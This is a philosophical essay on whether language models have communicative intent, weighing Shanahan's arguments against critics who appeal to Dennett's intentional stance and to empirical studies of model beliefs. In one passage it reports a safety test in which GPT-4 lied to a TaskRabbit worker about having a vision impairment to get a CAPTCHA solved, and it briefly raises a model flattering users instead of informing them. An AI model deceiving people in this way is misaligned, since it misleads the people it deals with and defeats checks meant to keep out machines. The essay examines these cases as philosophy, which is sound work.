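Shanahan draws his requirements for communicative intent from his description of Bob. They are weaker than Grice's, since Grice also required the speaker to intend that the audience recognise his intention. But anything that fails Shanahan's test also fails Grice's, because a speaker who has no idea that anyone is listening can't intend a listener to recognise anything.

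The claim about the surrounding program is hard to dispute for a system as simple as BOT, whose program only handles the script. But this shows only that the program contributes no intent. If the network did keep track of Alice and what she wanted, the system containing it would too. So the argument depends on the claim that the network knows nothing about her.

Shanahan lets Alice say casually that BOT "knew" where Burundi was. He treats this as a case of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. But even allowing for such casual talk, he says that "in no meaningful sense" does BOT know that a person is asking. This is odd, because BOT's hidden script opens by describing a conversation with "User, a human". If we can casually say that BOT knows geography because it completes sentences about Rwanda correctly, we should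 also be able to say that it knows its user is human because it replies suitably to a script about a human user. Shanahan could answer that BOT would print the same reply if nobody were at the keyboard. That is true, but Bob would also answer a good enough recording of Alice's voice, so this doesn't distinguish BOT from him.

### Little stars and encyclopedias

Shanahan supports his claim that the model knows nothing mainly by distinguishing knowledge of word patterns from knowledge of facts. A model may know which words usually follow which, but knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". As a test, he asks whether knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little. "Knowing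 that twinkle twinkle little" makes no sense, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything that could be true.

Shanahan is right that knowing which words are likely to come next differs from knowing a fact about the world, but having the first kind of knowledge doesn't rule out having the second, since Bob has both. The nursery rhyme also makes the case look easier than it is, because there is nothing to know about it beyond the order of its words. The Rwanda sentence states a geographical fact, which affects which words are likely in many other sentences, about borders, rivers, refugees and bus routes. A network could predict all those sentences by storing each pattern separately, or more compactly by storing where the countries are relative to each other. We can't tell which it does from its predictions alone.

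Shanahan accepts that a bare model may "encode" or "contain" knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. He compares it to Wikipedia, which contains the fact about Burundi but "knows" it only figuratively. The comparison suits his point about belief better than his point about intent. Wikipedia's article on Rwanda existed before Alice asked her question and is the same for every reader, whereas BOT's network computes a reply to her question. A search engine also responds to particular questions, and nobody thinks it is trying to tell them something, so responding to Alice isn't enough for intent. But because the network does respond to her, the encyclopedia is a poor guide to whether the network represents anything about her.

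### Emergence, Boris Frump and the sponge

One objection Shanahan considers is that a large network may have developed, as the best way to predict text, inner mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He grants that this is possible in a sense, since neural networks can approximate any computable function. But he replies that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood. A person can check a claim by looking for herself, consulting a book, asking someone who knows or debating it with others. The bare model can't compare its words with anything outside the text, so its mechanisms, "whatever they are", can't in themselves be sensitive to whether those words are true.

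This reply is less convincing when applied to intent. A conversation about Burundi doesn't put BOT in touch with Burundi, but BOT does receive messages from Alice. If she writes back that she meant the other Rwanda question, or that she is eight years old, the network receives evidence about her. A text-only system has much more contact with the person it talks to than with most of the things it talks about. So someone could accept everything Shanahan says about truth and still ask whether the network forms a picture of its reader.

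The next objection concerns post-training, which Shanahan calls fine-tuning. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A pretrained model given the words "Boris Frump is a" might be as likely to continue with a compliment as with a crude anatomical insult. If the developers then told raters to favour politically neutral replies, the trained model might continue with "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks this only slightly changes the question we put to the model, which is now: of the words that users and raters would approve of, which are most likely to come next?

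That change matters more than Shanahan acknowledges. The new question is about how people will react to the text as well as the text itself, so we can no longer describe what the model does without mentioning an audience. Grice's analysis begins with an effect on an audience. This still isn't an intention, because a network can come to produce sentences that please people without representing those people at all, as flowers came to attract bees.

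Shanahan also imagines a developer who skips pretraining and instead has an astronomical number of people rate a network's random output over geological stretches of time. Occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" would appear and get approved. Phrases would follow, then sentences, until the network could do what an ordinarily trained model does. He concludes that the nature of the finished network matters more than how it was made. If that's right, he can't rely on Bender and her colleagues' argument about what the training data left out, and has to look at the finished network instead.

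Shanahan also considers embodied systems such as SayCan, in which a language model helps control a robot. When told to deal with a spill, the model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are feasible at that moment, and the robot takes the action with the best combined score. Shanahan allows that this may tie the model's words to things in the world. He remains cautious because the model learned its language from text rather than by talking to people while doing things with them, and because its repertoire is tiny. He says that whether one may speak of communicative intent in such a system depends "on exactly how the LLM is embodied".

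In SayCan, though, the model's descriptions of actions mainly serve to steer the robot. They are connected to physical objects, such as sponges, but have hardly any audience. A chatbot that can only exchange text has an audience but lacks that connection to objects. A system can therefore come closer to having beliefs about the world without coming closer to communicating them to anyone.

Shanahan's argument doesn't prove that machines can't have intentions, and he doesn't claim that it does. He denies arguing that a system based on a language model "could never, in principle" warrant description in terms of beliefs or intentions. He is cautious even about the bare model, writing only that it "may not by itself be the kind of thing" that could have communicative intent.

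### The task and the mechanism

Shanahan's critics mostly accept his description of what a model computes, but deny that it settles how the model computes it or what else is true of the model. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) challenge his remark that next-token prediction is, as "an engineering fact", what a language model does. They ask why he stops there instead of giving an even lower-level description, that the model multiplies arrays of numbers and does nothing with words. If that description leaves out something important, "predicts the next token" may too.

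They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why only the first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s, or why it is so bad at advising on whisking eggs. To explain that, we need to know what associations among words it has learned. They compare explaining a model only by token prediction to the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. Organisms copy genes and pass them on, but most biologists and philosophers now think that one also has to look at how genes work together in a genome, and at the organisms that live or die. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph token by token, but the order of assembly doesn't explain why the paragraph is coherent.

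Their other argument is that redesigning a thing for a new use can change its function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and it became a toy when its makers redesigned it as one, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company changed the formula for that purpose, so they hold that it remains a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh because post-training redesigns them to answer questions and give advice.

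This is a good argument that a chatbot's function is to answer questions, but it shows very little about intent. Play-Doh's function is to amuse children, but it doesn't intend to amuse them. The three philosophers don't claim that their argument shows intent, and they even leave aside whether models are sensitive to the meanings of words.

Millière and Buckner's version applies more directly. They use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system can't have some mental capacity because we can describe its operations in plainer terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is just firing neurons. Millière and Buckner say that such an argument works only with evidence that a system fitting the plainer description couldn't carry out the process in question.

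Shanahan sets a more demanding standard for reasoning. A model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons, because an inference can be valid whatever its words mean: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. But he says that to trust a bare model's reasoning fully, we would have to take the network apart and find a mechanism whose steps follow the logic of the problem. So his test for reasoning depends on the model's inner workings. His critics want to test for intent the same way, and it's hard to see why they shouldn't, since choosing words for their effect on someone partly involves working out how to achieve an end.

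In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that use a model's training or mechanism to explain away its apparent mental states. Some conclude that we don't need mental states to explain what the model does, and others that its history or construction rules them out. Arguments of the first kind have to show that the mental and mechanical explanations compete, and that the mechanical one is better.

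The authors doubt both points. An account of someone's neurons doesn't normally compete with an account of her reasons, and predicting tokens includes countless smaller tasks, such as adding 2 and 2 or finishing a syllogism. Saying that a model predicts tokens also explains too much, because it is true whether the model passes a test or fails it. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test, a story in which Sally leaves the room, Anne moves Sally's marble, and the question is where Sally will look for it. If we say that the model tracks what characters believe, we expect it to pass other tests of the same ability. If we say only that it predicts the next token, we have no idea whether it will pass them.

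Shanahan's argument needs the claim that BOT knows nothing about Alice. This is stronger than saying that we can explain BOT's answer without assuming such knowledge, so he must show that something about next-token prediction rules it out. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to Bender that models may well learn to represent people's mental states, particularly during post-training, where the reward comes from an estimate of what people prefer. They don't show that models do this, but the possibility is enough to block the inference that a model lacks such knowledge just because it was trained to predict the next token.

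### Bob as a next-word predictor

To test this reply, we can describe Bob the way Shanahan describes BOT. If we asked Bob the question about Rwanda a hundred times, each time with no memory of the others, he might say "I think it's Burundi" 60 times, "I think it's Uganda" 20 times and "No idea" 20 times. The probability that his first word is "I" is then .8, and the probability that "Burundi" follows "I think it's" is 60 out of 80, or .75. Multiplying the two gives .6, which is how often he gives the right answer. In principle, we could tabulate the probability of Bob's next word in every context, which is just what a bare model gives.

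Bob still wants Alice to know where Burundi is, and the table describes the words that result. A table like this can describe the output of anything that produces text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that generating a document by repeatedly predicting the next token is "statistically equivalent" to generating the whole document. So a system that writes one word at a time may still think further ahead.

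The paper's main result supports a related point about training. Roughly, if a test can tell long stretches of a model's output from real text, that test can be used to improve the model's prediction of single tokens. A model that is good enough at predicting single tokens must therefore also get the longer patterns right. People's purposes create long patterns in their writing. For example, someone writing a letter to borrow money builds up to the request over several paragraphs, so a model would have to reproduce that build-up to predict such letters well.

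A system can reproduce the pattern of a purpose without having one. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list that people had written in advance. Millière and Buckner use this machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as the sceptical hypothesis that evidence about language models has to refute. If the list contained Bob's replies, in the proportions in which he gives them, Blockhead would have the same next-word probabilities as Bob but no wish to tell Alice anything.

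So the description fits a speaker with communicative intent and a machine without it equally well. The critics are right that Shanahan's premise about what the bare model computes doesn't support his claim that it knows nothing of Alice. But the reply gives no reason to think that the model knows anything about her. It makes the answer depend on the network's inner workings and on what the system does in situations where Bob and Blockhead would behave differently.

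### What a defender can still hold

A defender of Shanahan can first point out that we know of Bob's intentions because we know he is a person, and we know from our own case what people are doing when they answer questions. We didn't learn of them from the table. For BOT, our evidence is mostly text. People with intentions wrote the text it learned from, so a network that had picked up their phrasing would sound as if it had intentions whether it did or not.

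*Deflating Deflationism* concedes this for reports of conscious experience. A model trained on people's descriptions of pain will produce descriptions of pain. The training completely explains the output, and this explanation does compete with the idea that the model is in pain. The same goes for a chatbot that prints "I just wanted to let you know". But if a system changed its explanation after discovering that the reader had misunderstood a particular step, its training on many explanations would account for the change much less completely.

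Another defence is that a bare model is the wrong sort of thing to have intentions, because it does nothing until a program runs it and picks a token. Even if its activations represented Alice's beliefs in detail, intending to tell her something would mean acting on those representations. This defence seems right, and it supports Shanahan's claim as stated, about the bare model. But it also makes that claim irrelevant to whether ChatGPT or Claude has communicative intent, because those are whole systems.

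Defenders can also drop the premise about token prediction and argue from behaviour. Millière and Buckner do this, even though they named the Redescription Fallacy. They say that a speaker's communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit with her other aims and beliefs. A lecturer who intends to explain utilitarianism has smaller intentions within that one, such as raising a particular counterexample. A model, by contrast, will give accurate information about birds if asked to respond as a bird scientist, but may say that birds are robots if asked to respond as a conspiracy theorist. They also imagine a model ending a story about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position". Either the company or the woman could be in the strong position, and they doubt there is a fact about which one the model meant.

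This argument is better than the one from sequence prediction because evidence could count against it, and some already does. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2024 that language models lack the capacity for long-term planning, but that claim is out of date now that systems can complete hours of connected work. The point about conflicting personas has held up better, although an actor or a barrister can also argue opposite sides on successive days and intend something each time.

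Examining a network's internal states may not settle the question by itself either. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of matching a model's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to work without evidence from behaviour. If they are right, a defender of Shanahan's argument needn't concede when a researcher finds a pattern of activations and labels it "intends to inform the user". The pattern would also have to affect the model's behaviour as such an intention would, across many situations.

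### The 2024 clarification

In a November reply to his readers, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies saying that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so can't have a mind. Many readers had understood him that way. The blog post *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds*, for instance, objects to "categorical reductionist statements" in his work. Shanahan regrets some of his sentences. He had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now prefer "cast as".

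Shanahan explains that his subject was always the use of words. He works in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which traces many philosophical puzzles to words taken too far from the everyday situations where they are normally used. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, this is shorthand for saying that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" of what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. He had already written in a footnote to the 2022 paper that by asking whether X "really" has Y he meant whether, once we know more about X, we still want to use the word Y.

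The note concerns belief and doesn't return to communicative intent. If we apply the same translation, "BOT has no communicative intent" becomes something like "it would be misleading to say that BOT meant to tell Alice something, though it would be natural to say so of Bob". This claim is more modest and easier to defend. People can say that a satnav told them to turn left without misleading anyone. Saying that it *meant* to tell them would suggest that they could ask it what it had in mind, or blame it for not mentioning roadworks. For a system as simple as BOT, those expectations would be mostly wrong.

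The translation also changes what the critics' evidence would show. A claim about the right use of a word can't rule out any discovery about a network's mechanisms, and such discoveries are what might make us want to use the word. But Shanahan's original paper also says that a bare model's mechanisms can't be sensitive to the truth of its sentences, which is a factual claim about mechanisms and harder to translate. A network that works out a sum in order to predict its last digit seems to be a counterexample, and it remains one if the claim is called a remark about language.

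### From the bare model to the robot

In the same note, Shanahan ranks systems by how appropriate it is to speak of their beliefs without caveats. The bare model, which he now calls "hardly an interesting case", ranks lowest. He explains the rest of the ranking with the example of a person who is asked whether a pot of water is full, and who walks over, looks in and answers. He thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this, in which someone finds something out and then acts and speaks differently. A simple chatbot can't take part in them, however well it converses.

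Communicative intent has a different home, in telling, asking and promising. If we extend the ladder to it, the same additions matter for different reasons:

| System | For belief, according to Shanahan | For communicative intent, by extension |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Misleading, because it is completely passive | It doesn't address anyone |
| Simple chatbot | Natural as loose talk | It has an addressee who can answer, object and misunderstand |
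| Chatbot that takes images | Less need for caution | Little changes, unless the images show the addressee or what she is looking at |
| System that can also search, run code or take other actions | Less need again | It can pursue a goal, and may do so by writing to people |
| Robot, or avatar in a virtual world | Closest to the word's home | It can share a scene with its addressee, point at things and see her reaction |

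For belief, the large gap is between systems that only converse and systems that can also perceive the world. Communicative intent seems to depend less on perception. Bob could tell Alice about Burundi by telephone without seeing anything in her kitchen, but he would need some grasp of her as someone who wants to know. A chatbot on the second rung already has evidence from the conversation that the user wants to know something. Whether it grasps this depends on how its network uses that evidence, which can't be determined from its place on the ladder.

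The assistants that people use in 2026 accept images, search the web and run code, which puts them on the fourth rung, below some robots. Shanahan's 2022 conclusion about BOT, a chatbot with no tools, doesn't automatically apply to them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that when a model has tools, predicting the next token can amount to choosing what to do next. Its example is GeneGPT, a language model that can query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Querying a database is the kind of checking that Shanahan said made the word "belief" less misleading. But a query isn't addressed to anyone who could recognise an intention, so being able to make one brings GeneGPT no closer to communicating.

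Other actions on the same rung involve an audience. Millière and Buckner discuss a safety test in which GPT-4 had access to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, and asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in text the worker couldn't see, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. Millière and Buckner note that this is a single anecdote and that people had set the goal. Still, it is hard to describe what happened without mentioning what the worker was supposed to believe, which is what Shanahan said BOT had no understanding of. Lying also has the structure Grice described, since the liar relies on the hearer thinking that he is informing her.

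Shanahan orders systems by their contact with the world, not by how long they can pursue an aim, though intentions last and guide later steps. His later paper *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) helps to show why this matters by pointing out that a chatbot's computation could stop indefinitely between two tokens and then resume without changing the output. A cook can't stop like that, because the pan would boil over. An agent that has promised a customer an answer by Friday is more like the cook. If its computation stops until Monday, the customer will have gone elsewhere, and a competent agent will find that out and write something different. The 2025 paper is about consciousness and expressly leaves out tool use, image input, reasoning and memory between conversations, so it doesn't classify such agents.

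Shanahan doesn't seem to have revisited BOT's communicative intent in print. In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, he repeats that he isn't a reductionist and says that a chatbot's inability to find things out "isn't an inherent limitation". According to ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026), he used Wittgenstein to examine the mental attributes of language models in a lecture in London in May 2026, and also discussed agents that run around the clock.

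Shanahan has yet to say how much participation in our world would be enough. Storrs-Fox reports in *How To Think About Large Language Models* that the philosopher Anita Avramides pressed him on this at an Oxford colloquium in October 2024. She asked what exactly these systems lack, because otherwise we can't judge whether a future one has it, and she warned against devaluing our words by applying them to machines that are merely good enough. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam replied to Shanahan from the other side, pointing out that chess computers really do play chess. Playing chess requires only that the moves be legal and have some point in the game. Telling someone something requires more, because the speaker must intend to communicate with that person. A transcript of well-chosen sentences doesn't establish that intention, though a record of well-chosen moves is enough to show that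 a computer played chess.

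## Treating a model as if it had beliefs and aims: the intentional stance

Alice can predict a lot about Bob without knowing anything about his brain. If he wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, he will probably go to the fridge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett examined this kind of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and held that it also works for some machines. Shanahan relies on Dennett's idea when he lets Alice say that BOT "knew" where Burundi was, though he denies that the idea extends to communicative intent. To judge that denial, we need to know what we commit ourselves to when we say that a machine believes or wants something.

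### Three ways to predict a chess player

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applies three methods of prediction, which he calls stances, to a chess player inside the Game of Life, a simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway. The simulation runs on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and each either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is at the next step, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off.

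With the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics to predict what will happen. The Game of Life's only law is the rule above, so applying it to every cell always predicts the next step correctly.

With the *design stance*, we predict that a thing will work as its makers intended. Some small groups of cells behave like machine parts. A five-cell "glider" travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy one in four steps. Someone who knows this can predict the result of a collision without calculating the state of any cell, though stray cells sometimes interfere.

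In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of such parts, and it could run a chess program. A version that could also copy itself would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide. With the *intentional stance*, we treat what is on the screen as a player who knows the position and wants to win. We work out its best move and predict that the cells standing for that move will appear next. We can do this in our heads, whereas applying the rule would mean calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Predicting this way is riskier than applying the rule, because the program may play badly.

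The same three stances apply to BOT. We could in principle calculate every number in its network. We could rely on its makers having built it to answer questions, and so expect an answer without knowing which one. Or we could suppose that it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, and predict that it will say yes if Alice asks whether driving south from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, would take her to Burundi.

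### When a pattern is real

To decide whether the player on the screen really wants to win or it is only convenient to say so, Dennett first asks a simpler question about when a pattern is really there. He printed several frames of 900 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form bars, and added random errors. The frames ranged from one with almost no errors to one with so many that the bars disappeared. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. It's shorter to give the rule, "ten black, ten white, and so on", and then list the errors, except in the worst frame, where the list would be so long that the rule would save nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

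On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in what someone does and would do. We can test whether such patterns are real by betting on them. A gambler who bets that the next dot will continue the bars will sometimes lose but get rich overall, and so will one who bets that people will act on their beliefs and desires, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. Dennett concludes that beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as talk of them predicts behaviour this well. Neuroscience might in principle predict more, but the calculations would usually take too long to be worth doing. He calls his position mild realism. Unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view, it doesn't require each belief to be a separate item in the head, written in something like a language.

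### Shorthand or real pattern

Shanahan describes the intentional stance more modestly. His examples are remarks such as "My watch doesn't realise we're on daylight saving time" and "My phone thinks we're in the car park". He calls these useful shorthand for processes whose details we don't know or care about, and says they are harmless because nobody would ask the watch to get it right next time. Dennett sometimes wrote in a similar way. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett says we can decide on practical grounds whether to adopt the stance, without asking whether the object really has beliefs.

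Of the two readings, only Dennett's later view lets us argue from the intentional stance to real communicative intent. On that view, a chatbot would really aim to inform whenever attributing that aim gave us predictions we couldn't get as easily in another way. If the stance is only shorthand, no amount of successful prediction shows that a chatbot means anything by its words, just as being right about the phone doesn't show that it has thoughts.

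This makes Shanahan's denial hard to interpret. He says that BOT doesn't know a person is asking, "even under the licence of the intentional stance". But if the stance is shorthand, it should cover any phrase that is useful and misleads nobody, and "BOT wants to let you know" seems no worse than "my phone thinks we're in the car park". Shanahan could answer that people take such remarks more seriously when they concern chatbots, and he does warn that the temptation to see language models as human-like is "almost overwhelming". That may be true of people, but it isn't evidence about BOT.

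Shanahan's claim is more convincing as a claim about prediction. "BOT gives correct answers" and "BOT wants Alice to know the answer" both lead us to expect the word "Burundi", and BOT does nothing else that could distinguish them. Bob, however, would correct Alice if she misheard him and started looking for Brunei on the map. We would predict this from his wanting her to know the answer, but couldn't from his being good at geography alone. So Shanahan is right about BOT, but because BOT does so little, not because it predicts sequences.

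### Frankish's chat game

Current assistants do more than BOT. If Alice writes that she can't find Brunei near Rwanda, an assistant will very probably point out the mix-up. Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that we can predict this without supposing that the assistant wants to inform her, even though he accepts Dennett's standard for belief.

Frankish, a philosopher of mind, chose this standard because it is generous to machines in that it depends on what a system does, not on how it works inside. He tried it informally on ChatGPT, which gave Berdychiv, in Ukraine, as the place where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if she wanted to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, got married. ChatGPT's answers were all consistent with the first.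 Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to it the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. He credits it with that belief and millions of others, though in another trial it gave Paris as the place.

Desires are harder to attribute. On Dennett's account, we work out what a system wants partly from what it needs. A thirsty animal needs water, so we expect it to head for the pool. People need each other's cooperation, and they get it by informing, asking and warning. Frankish can't find any need that ChatGPT would meet by informing someone, so he thinks it implausible to credit it with a desire to inform. But denying that it has any such desire is awkward too, because we get our predictions by treating it as saying things for a reason, and people normally say things because they want to achieve something by it.

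To escape this dilemma, Frankish looks for a different desire. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it simply wants to play chess, even though it doesn't play for enjoyment or company. Similarly, he suggests, a chatbot wants to play the "chat game". The game's only player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that would count as cooperative in human conversation. The rules are roughly Grice's maxims of conversation, which require a speaker to be suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change them for a session by asking for fiction or for answers in verse, for example. On Frankish's view, ChatGPT says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believes that he did, believes that this is relevant and wants to make a good move. He holds that it has a great many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play the chat game, and that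 it never asserts, advises or warns.

Frankish also considers whether a chatbot might be playing a next-word-prediction game instead. He replies that interpreting the chatbot this way would be much less useful for predicting its behavior, since we would have to attribute to it very detailed beliefs about sequences of words. This counts against treating next-token prediction as the only correct account of what a chatbot is doing, at least for anyone who accepts Dennett's standard.

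But wanting to play a game doesn't rule out wanting other things. A chess computer that wants to play chess will at some point also want to capture a bishop. Frankish allows chatbots such instrumental desires, but only to produce particular pieces of text. Grice's maxims seem to require more, because how informative a reply is depends on what the reader already knows. A good player would therefore have reason to try to tell the reader something she doesn't know. An instrumental desire to inform is enough for communicative intent. A guide who explains a cathedral only because it's her job still intends to tell the visitors about it.

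Frankish could appeal to Dennett's principle of parsimony, under which we should attribute no more than we need for prediction. For a text-only conversation, he may well be right. A system that wants Alice to know the answer will clear up her confusion about Brunei, and so will one that only wants to write what a cooperative speaker would write.

The two aims lead to different behaviour when there is something to do besides reply. Suppose an assistant with access to email must make sure a customer knows about a product recall, and its message bounces. A system that aims for her to know will look for another address, but a player of the chat game has nothing to reply to, because she hasn't written anything. If the game is enlarged to include sending emails, and a good move is one that results in the customer knowing about the recall, then the player also aims for her to know.

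*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a related point about an agent whose many conversations over a day lead to a party. Unless we attribute to the agent the goal of making the party happen, little connects the conversations or explains why the party happened. Frankish himself says we credit people with more than a desire to play the chat game because their talk is connected to so much else they do. The same is now true, to a smaller extent, of agents that write to people while carrying out a task.

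So we can predict ordinary question-answering without attributing an aim to inform, but we may need to attribute one to predict some of the work that agents now do. Even then, this aim satisfies only the first of Grice's three clauses. The assistant may want the customer to know about the recall without also wanting her to recognise that aim, and whether it wants both will rarely affect our predictions.

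### The case for and against a model's desires

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are less sure than Frankish about what a model wants. They distinguish two requirements of nearly every theory of belief and desire: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act.

They consider the evidence for internal representation strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program could predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Changing those activations changed the model's moves, which suggests that it was using the activations to keep track of the board.

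A system could represent a great deal, however, and still behave too erratically to count as wanting anything. One worry is that a chatbot can only produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing. They also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the responder, which they take as tentative evidence that it was acting strategically.

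In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein add coding agents, which break an objective into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the test failed and intends to fix the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons to hesitate. Users set the agent's goals, and each session begins with no memory of earlier ones. Post-training may also produce only shallow tendencies, which compete with the system prompt and the user's instructions and don't form a coherent set of desires.

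The points about goals and memory matter less for communicative intent than for having a mind in general. A receptionist can intend to communicate a message even if somebody else gave her that aim and she forgets the message once she has delivered it. The point about competing tendencies is more serious. It is related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the greatest threat to their case. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means.

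They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote for you on Monday. Or perhaps one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behavior, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If each session has its own agent, the one answering Alice could intend to tell her about Burundi, though it would be unclear whose intent that was. If the steady aim is to please her, informing her would only be a means to that end, and the model would stop doing it whenever flattery worked better.

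### Sixteen prompts and one degree of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein wanted more research on how stable models are across prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for stability of belief. They asked whether a single number for how strongly a model believes a claim is enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

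The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the language model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, it read part of a game and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read about an experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in one condition than in the other.

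Smolin and Wilder gave each language model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision at one of four levels of risk, and they described each level in three ways. For example, a prompt might

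- tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%;
- state that missing a case would cost four times as much as a needless screening;
- offer a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.

These are equivalent for anyone who only wants the highest average score. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains an average of 4p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 1/5.

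Smolin and Wilder then fitted a simple statistical model to the answers. It gives the language model a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, for each case. It also gives each decision a threshold t, and a number β for how sharply the language model's choices change around that threshold. In terms of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), the formula is

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β.

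With a threshold of 20% and β = 2, a degree of belief of 30% gives a 75% chance of screening the patient, and one of 10% gives a 16% chance. After fitting the thresholds and the βs, Smolin and Wilder took cases they had set aside, estimated z from the three answers about likelihood, and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

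For the most capable language models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance measures how often predictions put cases in the right order. For example, if the language model chose to screen one patient and not another, the prediction is right about that pair if it gave the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The predictions also explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers, where always guessing the average answer to each question would explain none. Weaker language models did worse on both measures.

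Several other results support the idea that one number per case is enough. Allowing two didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable language models, the predictions remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model without one of the domains, or without one of the three ways of describing the risk. Asking these models outright for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the choice as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

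By Dennett's standard, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs. It doesn't show that they want anything, because in twelve of the thirteen decisions the prompt supplied the rule or the payoffs. Someone can work out which bets are worth taking without having any interest in gambling. The questions also didn't depend on who was asking or what that person already knew. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful description of the models' behaviour. They accept that a sceptic could grant all of the results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they note that they tested only one-off decisions. A comparable study of intent would vary what a reader knew and how the model could reach her, and test whether one inferred aim predicted the model's behaviour each time.

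### Limits of the stance

A hospital program that calculated each patient's risk from a formula and compared it with a threshold would answer almost all the kidney questions correctly, though few people would say it believed anything. Dennett faces the same problem with thermostats. As Frankish explains, Dennett allows that we may treat a thermostat as wanting to maintain a certain state and, at most, as believing that something is too something. We may not treat it as having beliefs about rooms or temperatures, since it can't tell these from anything else.

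*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that we may use such concepts only when they unify episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. This would exclude thermostats, and presumably the hospital program, because one simple mechanism explains everything each of them does. Language models do better by this rule, since "it has a degree of belief and acts on it" connects what they do with patients, werewolves and experiments. An aim to inform would likewise have to connect episodes such as clearing up a confusion about Brunei and looking for a second email address.

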